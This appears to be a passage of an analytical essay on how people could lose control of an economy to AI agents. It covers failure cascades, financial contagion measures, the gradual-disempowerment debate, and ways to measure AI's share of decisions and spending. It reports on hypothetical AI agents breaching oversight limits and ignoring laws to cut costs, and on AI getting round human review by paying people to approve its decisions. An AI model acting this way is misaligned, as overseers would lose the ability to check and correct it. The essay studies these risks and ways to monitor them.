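Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One failure causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original failure, is

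1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

A cascade that starts with one failure averages 2 failures in total at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. Small changes matter more as R approaches 1, so going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the average to 20. At R = 1 or more, the average has no finite limit in this model, although many cascades still die out early by luck.

An economy has a limited number of firms, so as failures spread, more of each failing firm's neighbours have already failed. Epidemiologists handle the same problem with a standard equation, z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where z is the share of a population that a large outbreak eventually reaches and R is the average number of others each case infects at the start. Applied to firms, it gives about 18 per cent at R = 1.1 and 80 per cent at R = 2. The equation assumes that any firm can affect any other equally easily, which is not true of supply chains, so the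 figures only indicate how quickly the damage grows once R passes 1.

An investigator can rearrange the first formula to estimate R from past events. If k firms failed for reasons of their own and N failed in all, then R is roughly 1 − k/N. Forty failures that began at four firms would give R = 0.9. But the estimate depends on correctly identifying what caused each failure. If the other 36 firms had all installed the same faulty update, nothing spread between them and the true value of R is zero. The remedy would also be different, because keeping more stock in the depots reduces R but doesn't repair the update.

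R also changes with circumstances. When the shops hold two weeks' stock, a distributor can miss a delivery without affecting anyone, and R may be close to zero. If the shops cut their stock to three days, R rises even though no agent has become less reliable. An estimate from a good year may be much too low for a bad one, particularly if the first failures use up the spare stock that would have prevented later ones.

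Failures can have a common cause and also spread from firm to firm. If a shared fault stopped ten firms directly and each failure caused 0.9 more on average (R = 0.9), 100 firms would fail in total. To separate the two effects, an investigator can compare firms by which model they use and whom they trade with.

| Firms | If a shared model failed | If failure spread through trade | If the cause was outside AI, such as a closed port |
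|---|---|---|---|
| Use the suspect model, no trade with failed firms | Fail | Keep working | Fail if they need the port |
| Use another model or none, trade with failed firms | Keep working | Fail after a delay | Fail if they need the port |
| Use another model or none, no trade with failed firms | Keep working | Keep working | Fail if they need the port |

Firms that trade with each other often buy the same software, so it will usually be hard to tell whether their failures came from the software or from the trade. The most informative firms are the unusual ones that share only the software or only the suppliers, such as a distributor that uses the suspect model but buys only from local farms, or one that still orders by telephone from the same suppliers as everyone else.

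### What finance measures, and what it misses

The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that recent losses of control over AI agents had so far occurred in cyberspace but "could easily occur in financial markets", Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. Finance also has the most developed methods for judging how far trouble at one institution can spread through the whole system. Economists designed most of these methods for bank losses after the 2008 banking crisis, so anyone studying control over AI has to borrow them.

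One is CoVaR, which the economists Adrian and Brunnermeier developed. It builds on value at risk, a level of loss that a bank or a whole financial system should exceed only rarely, for example in 1 per cent of weeks. CoVaR is the value at risk of the system when a particular bank is in distress. The bank's contribution is the difference from normal conditions:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR when the bank is in distress − CoVaR when it is in its normal state.

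If the system's value at risk is 20 billion euros while the bank is healthy and 50 billion while it is in distress, ΔCoVaR is 30 billion. The bank did not necessarily cause the extra losses, because it may have lent to the same failing property developers as everyone else. Adrian and Brunnermeier acknowledge that the measure captures both the spread of distress and exposure to a common factor. These are the two explanations an investigator of AI failures most needs to tell apart, and the measure cannot do that by itself.

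SRISK, which Brownlees and Engle developed, works in the opposite direction. It starts with a severe fall in the whole stock market and estimates how much capital a firm would then lack:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k) × W × (1 − L).

Here D is the firm's debt, W is the market value of its shares, L is the fraction of that value they would be expected to lose in the crisis, and k is the fraction of its assets the firm must hold as capital. A bank with 95 billion euros of debt, shares worth 10 billion, an expected loss of half their value and a capital requirement of 8 per cent would have a shortfall of 7.6 − 4.6 = 3 billion euros. Adding up the positive shortfalls across firms shows how much capital the financial system might need in a crisis.

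An economist could adapt CoVaR to the food supply by estimating how much worse the country's worst weeks of deliveries become when one model supplier is in trouble. They could adapt SRISK by estimating how many deliveries each distributor could no longer make in a national shortage. Both estimates would need records of bad weeks, and there may be none since the agents took over. Banks, by contrast, have decades of daily share prices that include several crises.

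The greater weakness is that these measures only measure money. A firm can lose control of its purchasing and become more profitable, for instance if its AI agents cut costs by ignoring a law that reserves supplies for hospitals. Its share price would rise and its SRISK would probably fall. Capital also can't fill every gap. A government can give a bank 3 billion euros over a weekend, but it can't supply a distributor with experienced buyers that quickly.

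Financial authorities have also begun to monitor reliance on AI suppliers directly, which is more useful here. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* in October 2025. Its supplier indicators cover how critical a service is to the firms that buy it, how concentrated the market is and how easily a firm could switch. The Board found that most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring, with gaps in their data and no common definitions.

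In an April 2025 report on AI in the financial system, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of failures with a common cause. If many banks relied on a few models with the same weakness, they could all misjudge the same risk and lend too much to the same borrowers. A November 2024 survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority gives some idea of how much firms rely on the same suppliers. The three most common in each category accounted for 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms named, 44 per cent of the model providers and 33 per cent of the data providers.

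Figures like these can still understate how much firms share, because a firm may not know what its supplier's product runs on. A standard measure of concentration is the sum of the squared market shares. If ten software companies each supply a tenth of the distributors, the result is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, which suggests a competitive market. If eight of the ten build their product on the same AI model and the other two each use a different one, the concentration among models is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. Researchers who ask distributors only which company supplies their software would get 0.10.

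Even a complete map of suppliers would show only how many firms might fail together, not whether managers can still direct their AI agents or take the work back.

### The evidence to collect

Nobody has published an agreed list of evidence for telling many local losses of control from a systemic one. The calculations above suggest four things to record, and some existing registers have useful fields for them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, keeps a register of serious incidents that includes the sectors affected, the number of users, the duration and the user-hours lost, and a single entry can cover several sectors. A register for AI agents would also need to record the exact model and version.

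| Evidence | What to record | Suggests separate failures | Suggests a systemic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared models and suppliers | Model, version, date of last update, software vendor, cloud provider | Failed firms use no more common components than other firms do | Failed firms share a component that working firms lack |
| Timing | When each failure began, as well as when someone reported it | Failures scattered through the year | Many begin soon after one update, or follow each other along supply chains |
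| Spread between sectors | Who supplied whom, and which firm failed first | Failures stay inside the firms where they began | Hauliers, shops or banks fail after their suppliers or customers do |
| Absorption | Spare stock, staff and capacity at unaffected firms, and what the authorities did | Other firms cover the gap | Shortages continue after everyone has used what they had in reserve |

The first row requires information about firms that did not fail. Finding that 36 of 40 failed distributors use the same model would be strong evidence of a systemic failure if 20 per cent of all distributors in the country used it, but weak evidence if 90 per cent did. Incident reports alone can't provide this comparison, so an authority would also have to survey working firms, preferably before anything goes wrong.

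Near misses are also useful evidence because they happen more often than disasters. The opinion article in Eurasia Review argues for reports in a common format that state the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, how people contained it and what followed. It discusses voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026, which define "control incidents" as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight without anyone's instruction. Those practices are aimed mainly at the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Covering an economy would require distributors, hospitals and banks to file the same kind of report and name the model in each one. An authority could then notice that twelve firms had stopped the same wrong order in the same week, before another firm let it through.

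Absorption is the hardest of the four to judge from incident reports, because it depends mainly on firms that had no incident. Suppose the forty failed distributors normally deliver 30 per cent of the country's food. The others deliver 70 per cent and can increase their deliveries by a tenth, which replaces 7 of the missing 30 percentage points. Public stocks might cover another 10 for a while. That leaves 13 per cent of the country's food undelivered, even though no other distributor has lost control of anything. If the failed distributors had delivered only 5 per cent, the others could have replaced all of it, and the problem would have been local even with the same forty incident reports.

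## How control could be lost without any system malfunctioning

The forty distributors failed because their purchasing agents placed wrong orders. But people could also lose control of the food supply, or of a whole economy, even if every agent did exactly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for expecting this. In its account, AI systems slowly replace people in the economy, culture and the state, and people lose influence as they become less useful, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone.

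Their argument starts from the reasons why an economy gives people much of what they want. People influence it deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or choose an employer. They also influence it without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and most customers earn their money by working. In the United States, household spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, the value of everything the economy produces. Pay for work has stayed near 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. (The percentages overlap, since one divides GDP by who buys the output and the other by who earns the income from it.)

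If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, firms will employ fewer people, households will have less to spend, and what the economy produces will depend less on what they want. Competition speeds this up, because a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to rivals that don't. Governments could intervene, but they have less reason to listen to voters if their revenue comes from taxing AI profits, and AI companies can spend their wealth on lobbying. The loss of control may then be permanent, because people would no longer have the influence needed to reverse it.

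The AI researcher Andrew Critch told an earlier version as a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that manages their staff and recommends profitable decisions, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies. At first the web sells people cheap and plentiful goods, and even the companies' boards cannot tell whether it is serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually it uses up the farmland and drinking water, which people need but machines don't.

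The story ends the same way whether software replaces managers or engineers first. Critch argues that competition drives the process, so correcting or closing one company would only let another take its place.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, puts more weight on dependence. Companies need AI to keep up with rivals, then need more of it to keep up with the pace AI has set. People lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid. People end up as "passengers in an autonomous economy", much like the food distributors who dare not use their off switches. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch this in a few paragraphs without data, and Critch offers a story, so critics have mostly addressed the longer argument by Kulveit and colleagues.

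### Does an economy serve people because it needs them?

Few economists have joined the debate. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay on the reactions he had met, Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously. The economist Tyler Cowen replied directly in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). He called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but he was far from convinced.

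Cowen doubts that people were ever in control. He also points out that any one person has almost no bargaining power against a society that acts together against them, with or without AI. Societies rarely do this, except to extreme criminals, because their members don't collude. He sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against people either. If he is right, people are safe because the powerful are divided, and their safety depends much less on whether anyone needs their work.

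The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that AI systems could displace people simply by competing with them, so the argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't assume collusion. A typist, for example, can lose her living because nobody needs to hire her, even if nobody means her harm.

This deals with collusion, but it doesn't show that people lose influence when others stop needing their work. The best evidence Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from oil or similar sources and can ignore its citizens more easily because it depends less on taxing them. Norway is an obvious exception, though it was a democracy before it found oil. Pensioners are also hard to reconcile with the claim, since most do no paid work and shops still stock what they want. But they have savings and votes, and working people expect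 to become pensioners themselves.

Researchers could check whether governments and firms became less responsive to residents in places where human work became less important for any reason, such as an oil discovery. If residents kept their influence for decades through votes and savings alone, people's influence would depend less on their work being needed than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

### Who would receive the income?

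Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in arguing that AI could take over the complex work too.

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argues that the least productive sectors tend to grow as a share of the economy. Many of them are run or subsidised by the state, and he expects them to adopt AI slowly or badly. Food distributors might automate their purchasing in two years while school kitchens take twenty. Slow adoption would give people longer to respond, but it doesn't show that AI would stop replacing them.

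The share of income that goes to workers is a more informative test of the argument than wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by Korinek and Suh, wages grow for a while and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks, so rising wages would not settle whether the argument is right. The argument gains support if workers' share of income falls and the people AI replaces cannot find work that pays as well. It loses support if the share stays near 60 per cent while AI takes over more tasks.

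Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that even if wages disappeared, somebody would still receive the income. People own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies could push those wages down to what it costs to run a copy.

Davidson accepts that wealth would become much more concentrated, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. The less wealthy nine-tenths of households receive 70 per cent of the wages and 20 per cent of the income from capital, which gives them

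0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 50.

If AI reduces the workers' part from 60 to 10 and nothing else changes, they receive

0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 25.

People still receive all of the income, but the share that goes to most households has halved, although no AI system owns anything.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even the owners would keep their power. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author, adds the example of the English kings, who began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. These examples are weaker than they look, because Parliament took much of the kings' power openly, through a civil war and a revolution, and because both the kings and the landowners lost power to other people rather than to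 AI systems.

Mowshowitz gives a different reason for doubt. He expects many owners to let their AI systems act autonomously because it is more efficient, and thinks that many systems will end up under nobody's practical control. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to give up control, since an owner can let an AI system invest without supervision and still keep the profits. If owners routinely succeed when they try to withdraw their money or spend it against their systems' advice, that would be evidence that ownership still gives them control.

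### Would well-aligned AI systems serve people?

The claim that firms lose out by keeping people in charge depends on how strong competition is. Davidson complains that the paper is too abstract to show how strong it is, and asks for examples of strong incentives to do things that harm people, such as giving up food production.

The strength matters a great deal. Suppose firms that require human approval have 90 per cent of a market and grow by 2 per cent a year, while firms that don't require it have 10 per cent and grow by 7 per cent. The two groups reach the same size after

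ln 9 / ln(1.07/1.02) ≈ 46 years.

If the second group grows by 20 per cent a year instead, it catches up in less than 14 years. Kulveit and colleagues give no figure for the difference in growth. An economist could estimate it by comparing similar firms in the same industry. If firms with human approval kept their market share for years, the argument would be much weaker.

Davidson expects well-aligned AI systems to get the owners what they want, so the owners might lose nothing that matters even if competition removed people from almost every decision.

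Kulveit replies in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* by asking whom the AI is aligned to. Powerful companies and governments will probably build the most capable systems, and by then weaker AI systems will already have changed how those organisations work and what they reward. In the food example, a purchasing agent may pursue the distributor's aim of cutting costs, while no shopper has an agent with comparable reach. Every agent could pass a test of obedience to its owner even as shoppers lost influence over what the shops sell.

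Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI system to represent their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues propose a similar remedy. Its success would depend partly on whether ordinary households could get systems as capable as those large firms use. If they could, and firms and governments changed course as a result, the objection from alignment would be much stronger.

Davidson also argues that AI systems are unlikely to remain slightly misaligned for long. Systems aligned well enough would help researchers correct the remaining faults, while badly misaligned ones would seek power, which is a more familiar danger. This is a reasonable point about systems that serve their users imperfectly, but it doesn't apply to those that harm other people by doing exactly what their users want.

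### Could the law require human decisions?

A government could forbid firms to give certain decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI systems may own. But they expect such laws to be mostly stopgaps, because firms have more reason to evade a law the more profit it costs them.

According to Mowshowitz, an AI system could evade human review by paying someone to sign whatever it decided. Even honest reviewers, Mowshowitz argues, would achieve little if they did not understand the decisions, knew that the AI usually decided better than they did, and expected to lose their jobs if they slowed it down.

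Firms could also move abroad. In one version of Critch's story, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies and their banks. Some countries relax the rules to attract business, and their economies boom. The stricter countries then either relax their rules too or lose importance.

Davidson thinks coordination would be easier than this suggests. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and the states deal with each other repeatedly, so each has something to lose by cheating. Trustworthy AI advisers could help them reach an agreement. Countries also keep costly rules on food safety and working hours despite foreign competition, so they could keep a rule that requires human decisions even if it is expensive.

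If firms respond to the first such rules by moving their purchasing to countries without them, or by hiring reviewers who approve everything, Kulveit and colleagues will have been right to call the rules a stopgap. If firms stay and reviewers' refusals change what they buy, the law can do more than the argument implies.

### Would the state make up for lost wages?

Part of Davidson's answer to the loss of wages is that governments could tax the income of AI systems at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

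Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay citizens an allowance would make people dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. A government that taxes wages has to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy and willing to work. A government that taxes AI profits instead could stop paying the allowance, and citizens could not respond by withholding anything it needs. AI systems might also replace many of the officials and soldiers whose cooperation governments have always needed.

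In his essay, Kulveit complains that people often answer the argument by moving the problem elsewhere. They expect the state to make up for lost wages, culture and democratic institutions to keep the state honest, and economic policy to protect culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture would all depend less on people at the same time. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on one of them to rescue another, but it doesn't prove that all three would fail, since voters could still use the state to protect their incomes while elections work.

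Davidson grants that states may stop caring about most citizens, but he doesn't see how this would disempower everyone. He finds it hard to imagine how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose their power if they had truthful AI systems to warn them. He thinks a small group would probably rule, and could still give the systems new orders.

If a government's tax revenue shifts from wages to AI profits, observers could check whether voters still win public services and legal rights that the largest taxpayers oppose. If they do, that would be evidence that people can keep political power after their work loses its economic value.

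### Would people notice in time?

Gradual change gives people time to respond, while a sudden seizure of power might leave them none. Davidson argues that society will understand the problem much better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help, and he concludes that most of the work on the problem can wait.

Even a gradual loss of control could happen quickly. Mowshowitz discusses an estimate of five to ten years for the whole process and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. People could pass that point long before they suffer serious harm.

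Governments might also miss a gradual loss of control because they are focused on visible crises. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that they put their money and best analysts into those crises, and so lose the people who could have spotted or reversed a slower change. In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if governments adopt common safeguards. These figures depend on the assumptions of one author's model of a society that already has AGI, so they are weak evidence about any real country.

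Davidson gives a better reason for concern in trying to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of firms that adapt their systems for customers. Many customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the long-term danger. Some still buy truthful systems, but others dismiss the warnings as attacks on their status. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected.

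Noticing the loss of control may not be enough to reverse it. In Critch's story, people ask their governments to shut down the automated companies, but the governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Davidson's optimism would gain support if firms and governments took functions back from AI whenever they disliked the results. If taking them back became harder each year, and those who complained about AI kept extending its use, people would be seeing the problem but not correcting it.

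### Richer but with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, and may become much richer, but their influence over the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs although the economy as a whole is rich.

In the earlier calculation, the share of income going to most households fell from 50 per cent to 25 per cent. Suppose AI also triples the economy's total income, from 100 to 300. These households' combined income then rises by half, from 50 to 75. But when they want to keep a valley as farmland and a company wants it for data centres, they have a quarter of the economy's income to bid with, down from half.

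A finance ministry would probably see nothing wrong if output had tripled, most households could buy more, and AI agents had done what their owners asked. There would be no incidents to record. Courts might not help either. In Critch's story, nobody can prove that the automated companies do harm, because competition law judges harm by whether consumers are worse off, and the companies sell them cheap goods. To detect the loss of control, the ministry would have to measure human influence as well as income. Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions.

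A falling share of income is not always worth preventing. Landowners' share fell as industry grew, and few people would now want to reverse that. Households with an income of 75 might be content to let others decide where the data centres go. Relative disempowerment is a problem if people can no longer get things they care about or prevent something worse.

According to the paper, the worse outcome could happen because AI companies also need land, energy and raw materials. If the necessities that once cost these households 20 out of their income of 50 become four times as expensive, they will cost 80, more than the 75 the households now receive. The country's total income would still be 300, and average prices might hardly rise because entertainment and advice from AI may be almost free. The ministry could detect the problem by comparing the price of food, housing and heating with the income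 of ordinary households. But if it waited for that sign, most households would have only half their former share of the country's income with which to protect their access to food.

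## Measures of how much of the economy AI systems run

A ministry that did not want to wait until food became unaffordable could start with the five economic measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose: workers' share of national income, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the distribution of wealth between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people. They don't explain how to calculate any of these. Statistical agencies have published workers' share of national income for decades, and economists have made rough estimates related to AI's share of GDP. A ministry would have to use substitutes for the other three.

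### Workers' share of income

Statisticians calculate this share by dividing workers' pay and benefits by the value of what the economy produces. According to *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, American workers' share was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The series covers non-farm businesses, which produce about 76 per cent of GDP, and leaves out government and non-profit institutions.

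Other sources give different figures for the same country. The US Commerce Department divides workers' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy, which gave 49.6 per cent for the same quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. *Ücretin GSYH’deki payı Türkiye’de %34,5, dünyada %53* (Kıvanç, 2026) reports the International Labour Organization's figure for the United States as 55.8 per cent. An analyst can therefore compare a series with its own past, but would learn little by comparing it with another series.

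Both American series have fallen a long way, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. The economist Ray Perryman notes in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* that the share in the business series was usually between 60 and 66 per cent after the Second World War and still above 64 per cent in 2001. It dropped after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, long before any firm had an AI agent, and again from the start of 2025.

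The share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than pay per hour, whatever the reason. BLS reports that output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while pay per hour rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation. AI may have contributed to that gap, but so may the causes economists gave for the earlier decline, such as cheaper computers, imports from China, weaker unions and the growth of a few very productive companies.

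The share can also fall without any employer treating its workers differently. Suppose software firms and food firms each produce half of an economy's output, and that workers receive 40 per cent of it in software and 70 per cent in food. Workers' share overall is

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 70 = 55 per cent.

If software grows to two-thirds of output and nothing changes inside either industry, the share falls to

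2/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 70 = 50 per cent.

Something like this may be happening in the United States. According to the Hindustan Times article, Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about six times as much as the retailer Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. Much of the technology companies' profit comes from building AI systems. So the AI boom could lower workers' share through sales of chips and computing power even if no AI system had yet replaced a worker.

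Accounting makes the figure even harder to interpret. Some owners of law firms and hedge funds take their pay as profit for tax reasons. Computers wear out quickly, so a country that buys many of them must set aside more of its income to replace them, and that money goes to neither workers nor shareholders. Early figures also change. In September, BLS (2026) gave 52.8 per cent for the second quarter and called it the lowest on record. Two months later the Bureau called 53.0 per cent the lowest on record, so it must have revised the September figure upwards by at least about 0.2 points.

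The labour share can move a long way for reasons that have little to do with AI. Kıvanç reports that Turkey's fell from 40.2 per cent in 2016 to 26.1 per cent in 2022, then rose to 36.9 per cent by 2024. The fall was larger than the American one since 2001, and Turkish workers regained most of it in two years. The share is also a poor guide to how much control people in different countries have over their economies. Switzerland's is 71.1 per cent and Ireland's is 29.6 per cent, but that does not mean the Irish have less than half as much control as the Swiss.

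If workers' share of income fell faster at firms that use AI agents than at similar firms that don't, that would be much better evidence than the national figure. It would still only show who receives the income, which would support the first step in the argument for gradual disempowerment without establishing the later steps.

### AI's share of GDP

Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to count AI as its own category, separate from both labour and capital, but statisticians can't do this at present. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), explains that the national accounts have no line for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) says this is because AI is counted within larger categories such as semiconductors, software, and research and development, and it is often impossible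 to identify the services that incorporate it.

Statisticians normally use a satellite account to measure an activity that cuts across industries. They take the part of each industry in the ordinary accounts that belongs to the activity and add these parts together. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, mention that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has built such accounts for outdoor recreation, tourism and the marine economy, the last of which made up 1.8 per cent of the whole economy. In an earlier paper, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) set out how an account for the production of AI might work.

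Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, treated the AI sector as a single industry and estimated its output in the United States at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 per cent of the country's yearly income of about $33 trillion. They call the estimate preliminary and urge statistical agencies to start building satellite accounts.

Their figure measures the production of AI, but a ministry concerned about control would need to know how much AI systems produce or direct. Suppose the food wholesaler pays 30,000 euros a year for its purchasing agent, which places orders worth 20 million. A satellite account for AI would include the 30,000 euros, but the 20 million would appear as ordinary trade in food, even though the agent chose what to buy and from whom. AI systems could therefore do most of an economy's purchasing while AI's measured share of GDP stayed very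 small.

Falling prices could hide AI's growing role in the economy, even in the AI industry's own accounts. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI output grew by roughly 2,600 per cent a year, or 27-fold. GDP shares are based on what buyers pay, so if a country receives 27 times as much work from AI at a twenty-seventh of the price per unit, AI's share does not change. The share can also rise when AI systems do no additional work, for instance because companies are building data centres that have yet to open.

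To measure what AI contributes to other industries, an economist has to estimate what those industries would have produced without it. The BEA's *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* tried this indirectly. In its main model, AI raised productivity and let industries use fewer inputs, but the results were less robust under different assumptions about when AI had become widespread. Arora (2026), the BEA's director, names AI's impact on workers, productivity and the economy as one of three broad problems facing statistical agencies.

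### Decisions and spending

The fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI is closer to what a ministry would want to know. A researcher could estimate this by sampling firms, listing the choices each made last year about suppliers, prices, hiring and investment, and finding out who proposed each one and who could have refused it.

The result would depend heavily on how the researcher counted decisions. If an agent placed 10,000 orders of 100 euros each in a year, and managers signed ten contracts of 900,000 euros each, the agent would have made 99.9 per cent of the decisions but directed only 10 per cent of the money. If the firm then replaced one of its annual contracts with daily orders placed by the agent, the agent's count would rise by hundreds, even if the managers had fixed the supplier, price and quantity in advance. Leaving out small decisions would avoid this problem,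 but it would also exclude thousands of small orders that can together determine what a shop sells.

Firms' own reports would need the same care. Suppose an AI developer announced that its model led a quarter of the company's research, up from almost none six months earlier. The figure would depend on who decided which projects the model had led, and if the company used the model itself as the judge, the figure might be inflated. "Led" could also mean only that the model did most of the work, while a researcher could still have stopped any project at any time. And a figure for one AI developer would be little evidence of how a food distributor or a hospital makes decisions.

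Spending by AI systems without supervision ought to be easier to define. It is the total of all payments that an AI system starts and that nobody approves individually. Imagine that a distributor pays its suppliers 20 million euros a year. Its agent starts 12 million of those payments, and a manager approves 9 million order by order. Unsupervised AI spending is then

12 − 9 = 3 million euros, or 15 per cent of the total.

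Now the firm gives the manager a button that approves the whole day's orders at once. The measured figure drops to zero, though she examines less than before. A researcher would have to find out whether people really check what they approve, partly by measuring how often they override the system.

Banks and card companies record payments, but a payment that an AI agent makes from its employer's ordinary account looks like any other. National accounts with no line for AI don't show these payments separately either. A regulator could ask firms to mark payments that an agent starts and to record whether anyone approved them. The regulator would also need to exclude older automation, such as a program that reorders milk whenever stock falls below a set level, and to correct for inflation, because higher prices would raise an agent's spending even if it bought the same goods.

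High unsupervised spending can be harmless. The owners may have chosen the spending limit, may review the monthly totals and may be able to lower the limit within hours.

### Where the wealth accumulates

For the fifth measure, a researcher would rank industries by how much they depend on AI and compare how the value of the firms in each changes over time. The closest figure in current use is information-technology companies' share of S&P 500 profits, which was about 30 per cent over the past year, up from less than 20 per cent before the pandemic, according to FactSet data cited in the Hindustan Times article.

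This is a poor substitute. A company that makes AI chips may not let AI run its business, while a logistics company that does may be classified as transport. Profits can also fall again. Jason Draho of the bank UBS expects companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia to face competition that could make such large profits harder to earn.

A deeper problem with using industries to stand for people is that people can own shares in industries they don't work in. A nurse works in an industry that relies on human labour, but her pension fund may own shares in Nvidia. If those shares double in value, the measure records a shift of wealth towards AI-heavy industry, even though the nurse is also richer. To learn whether people like her had lost influence, a researcher would have to find out who owns the shares and whether the owners can change what the companies do.

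### What surveys of adoption count

Without these measures, governments rely mainly on surveys that ask whether firms use AI. One of the best is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which questions a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of businesses were using AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. Over the same months, between 20 and 23 per cent expected to use it within the next six months.

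Comparing these results with older ones is risky because the Bureau has broadened its question. Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. It then began to ask about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used AI only to do its accounts might have answered no in October and yes in December. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that adoption had already risen by 68 per cent under the old wording in the year to September 2025.

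The answer also depends on who is counted. Allen compares the Census survey with one that asks individuals whether they use generative AI, such as chatbots, for work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, uses a special set of questions about AI and weights firms by number of employees. The table's results all come from the months around the end of 2025.

| What researchers counted | Share using AI |
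|---|---|
| Firms, each counted once | About 18 per cent |
| Firms, weighted by number of employees | 32 per cent |
| Individuals who use generative AI for work | About 41 per cent |

Large firms use AI more than small ones, which explains the gap between the first two rows. The figure in the third row is probably higher partly because people try chatbots at work when their employer does not know or does not mind. For measuring a whole economy, weighting by employment makes more sense than counting a kiosk and a supermarket chain as one firm each.

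Firms have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes a BEA working paper that compared firms' expectations with results six months later. Based on firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023, the share using AI should have grown by more than a quarter, but it grew by only 14 per cent. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were. If firms keep predicting this accurately, a ministry might get several months' warning of a rise in adoption.

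A firm that answers yes in the survey may have given AI very little control. A bakery that uses AI for its accounts counts the same as a distributor that lets an agent do all of its purchasing. To measure control, a survey would have to ask firms which decisions their AI agents may make and how much money the agents can commit without approval.

### How independently the agents work

Developers could fill gaps in the surveys with records from their products. One measure of an agent's autonomy in use is how long it works, or how many actions it takes, before a person approves something, corrects it or stops it. *Counting AI*, from the Washington research institute Brookings, proposes bringing such records into official statistics through an index of how intensively each sector and region uses generative AI. The index would combine surveys with usage data from AI providers. *Counting AI* also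 recommends common standards for the data, since providers could otherwise define use differently.

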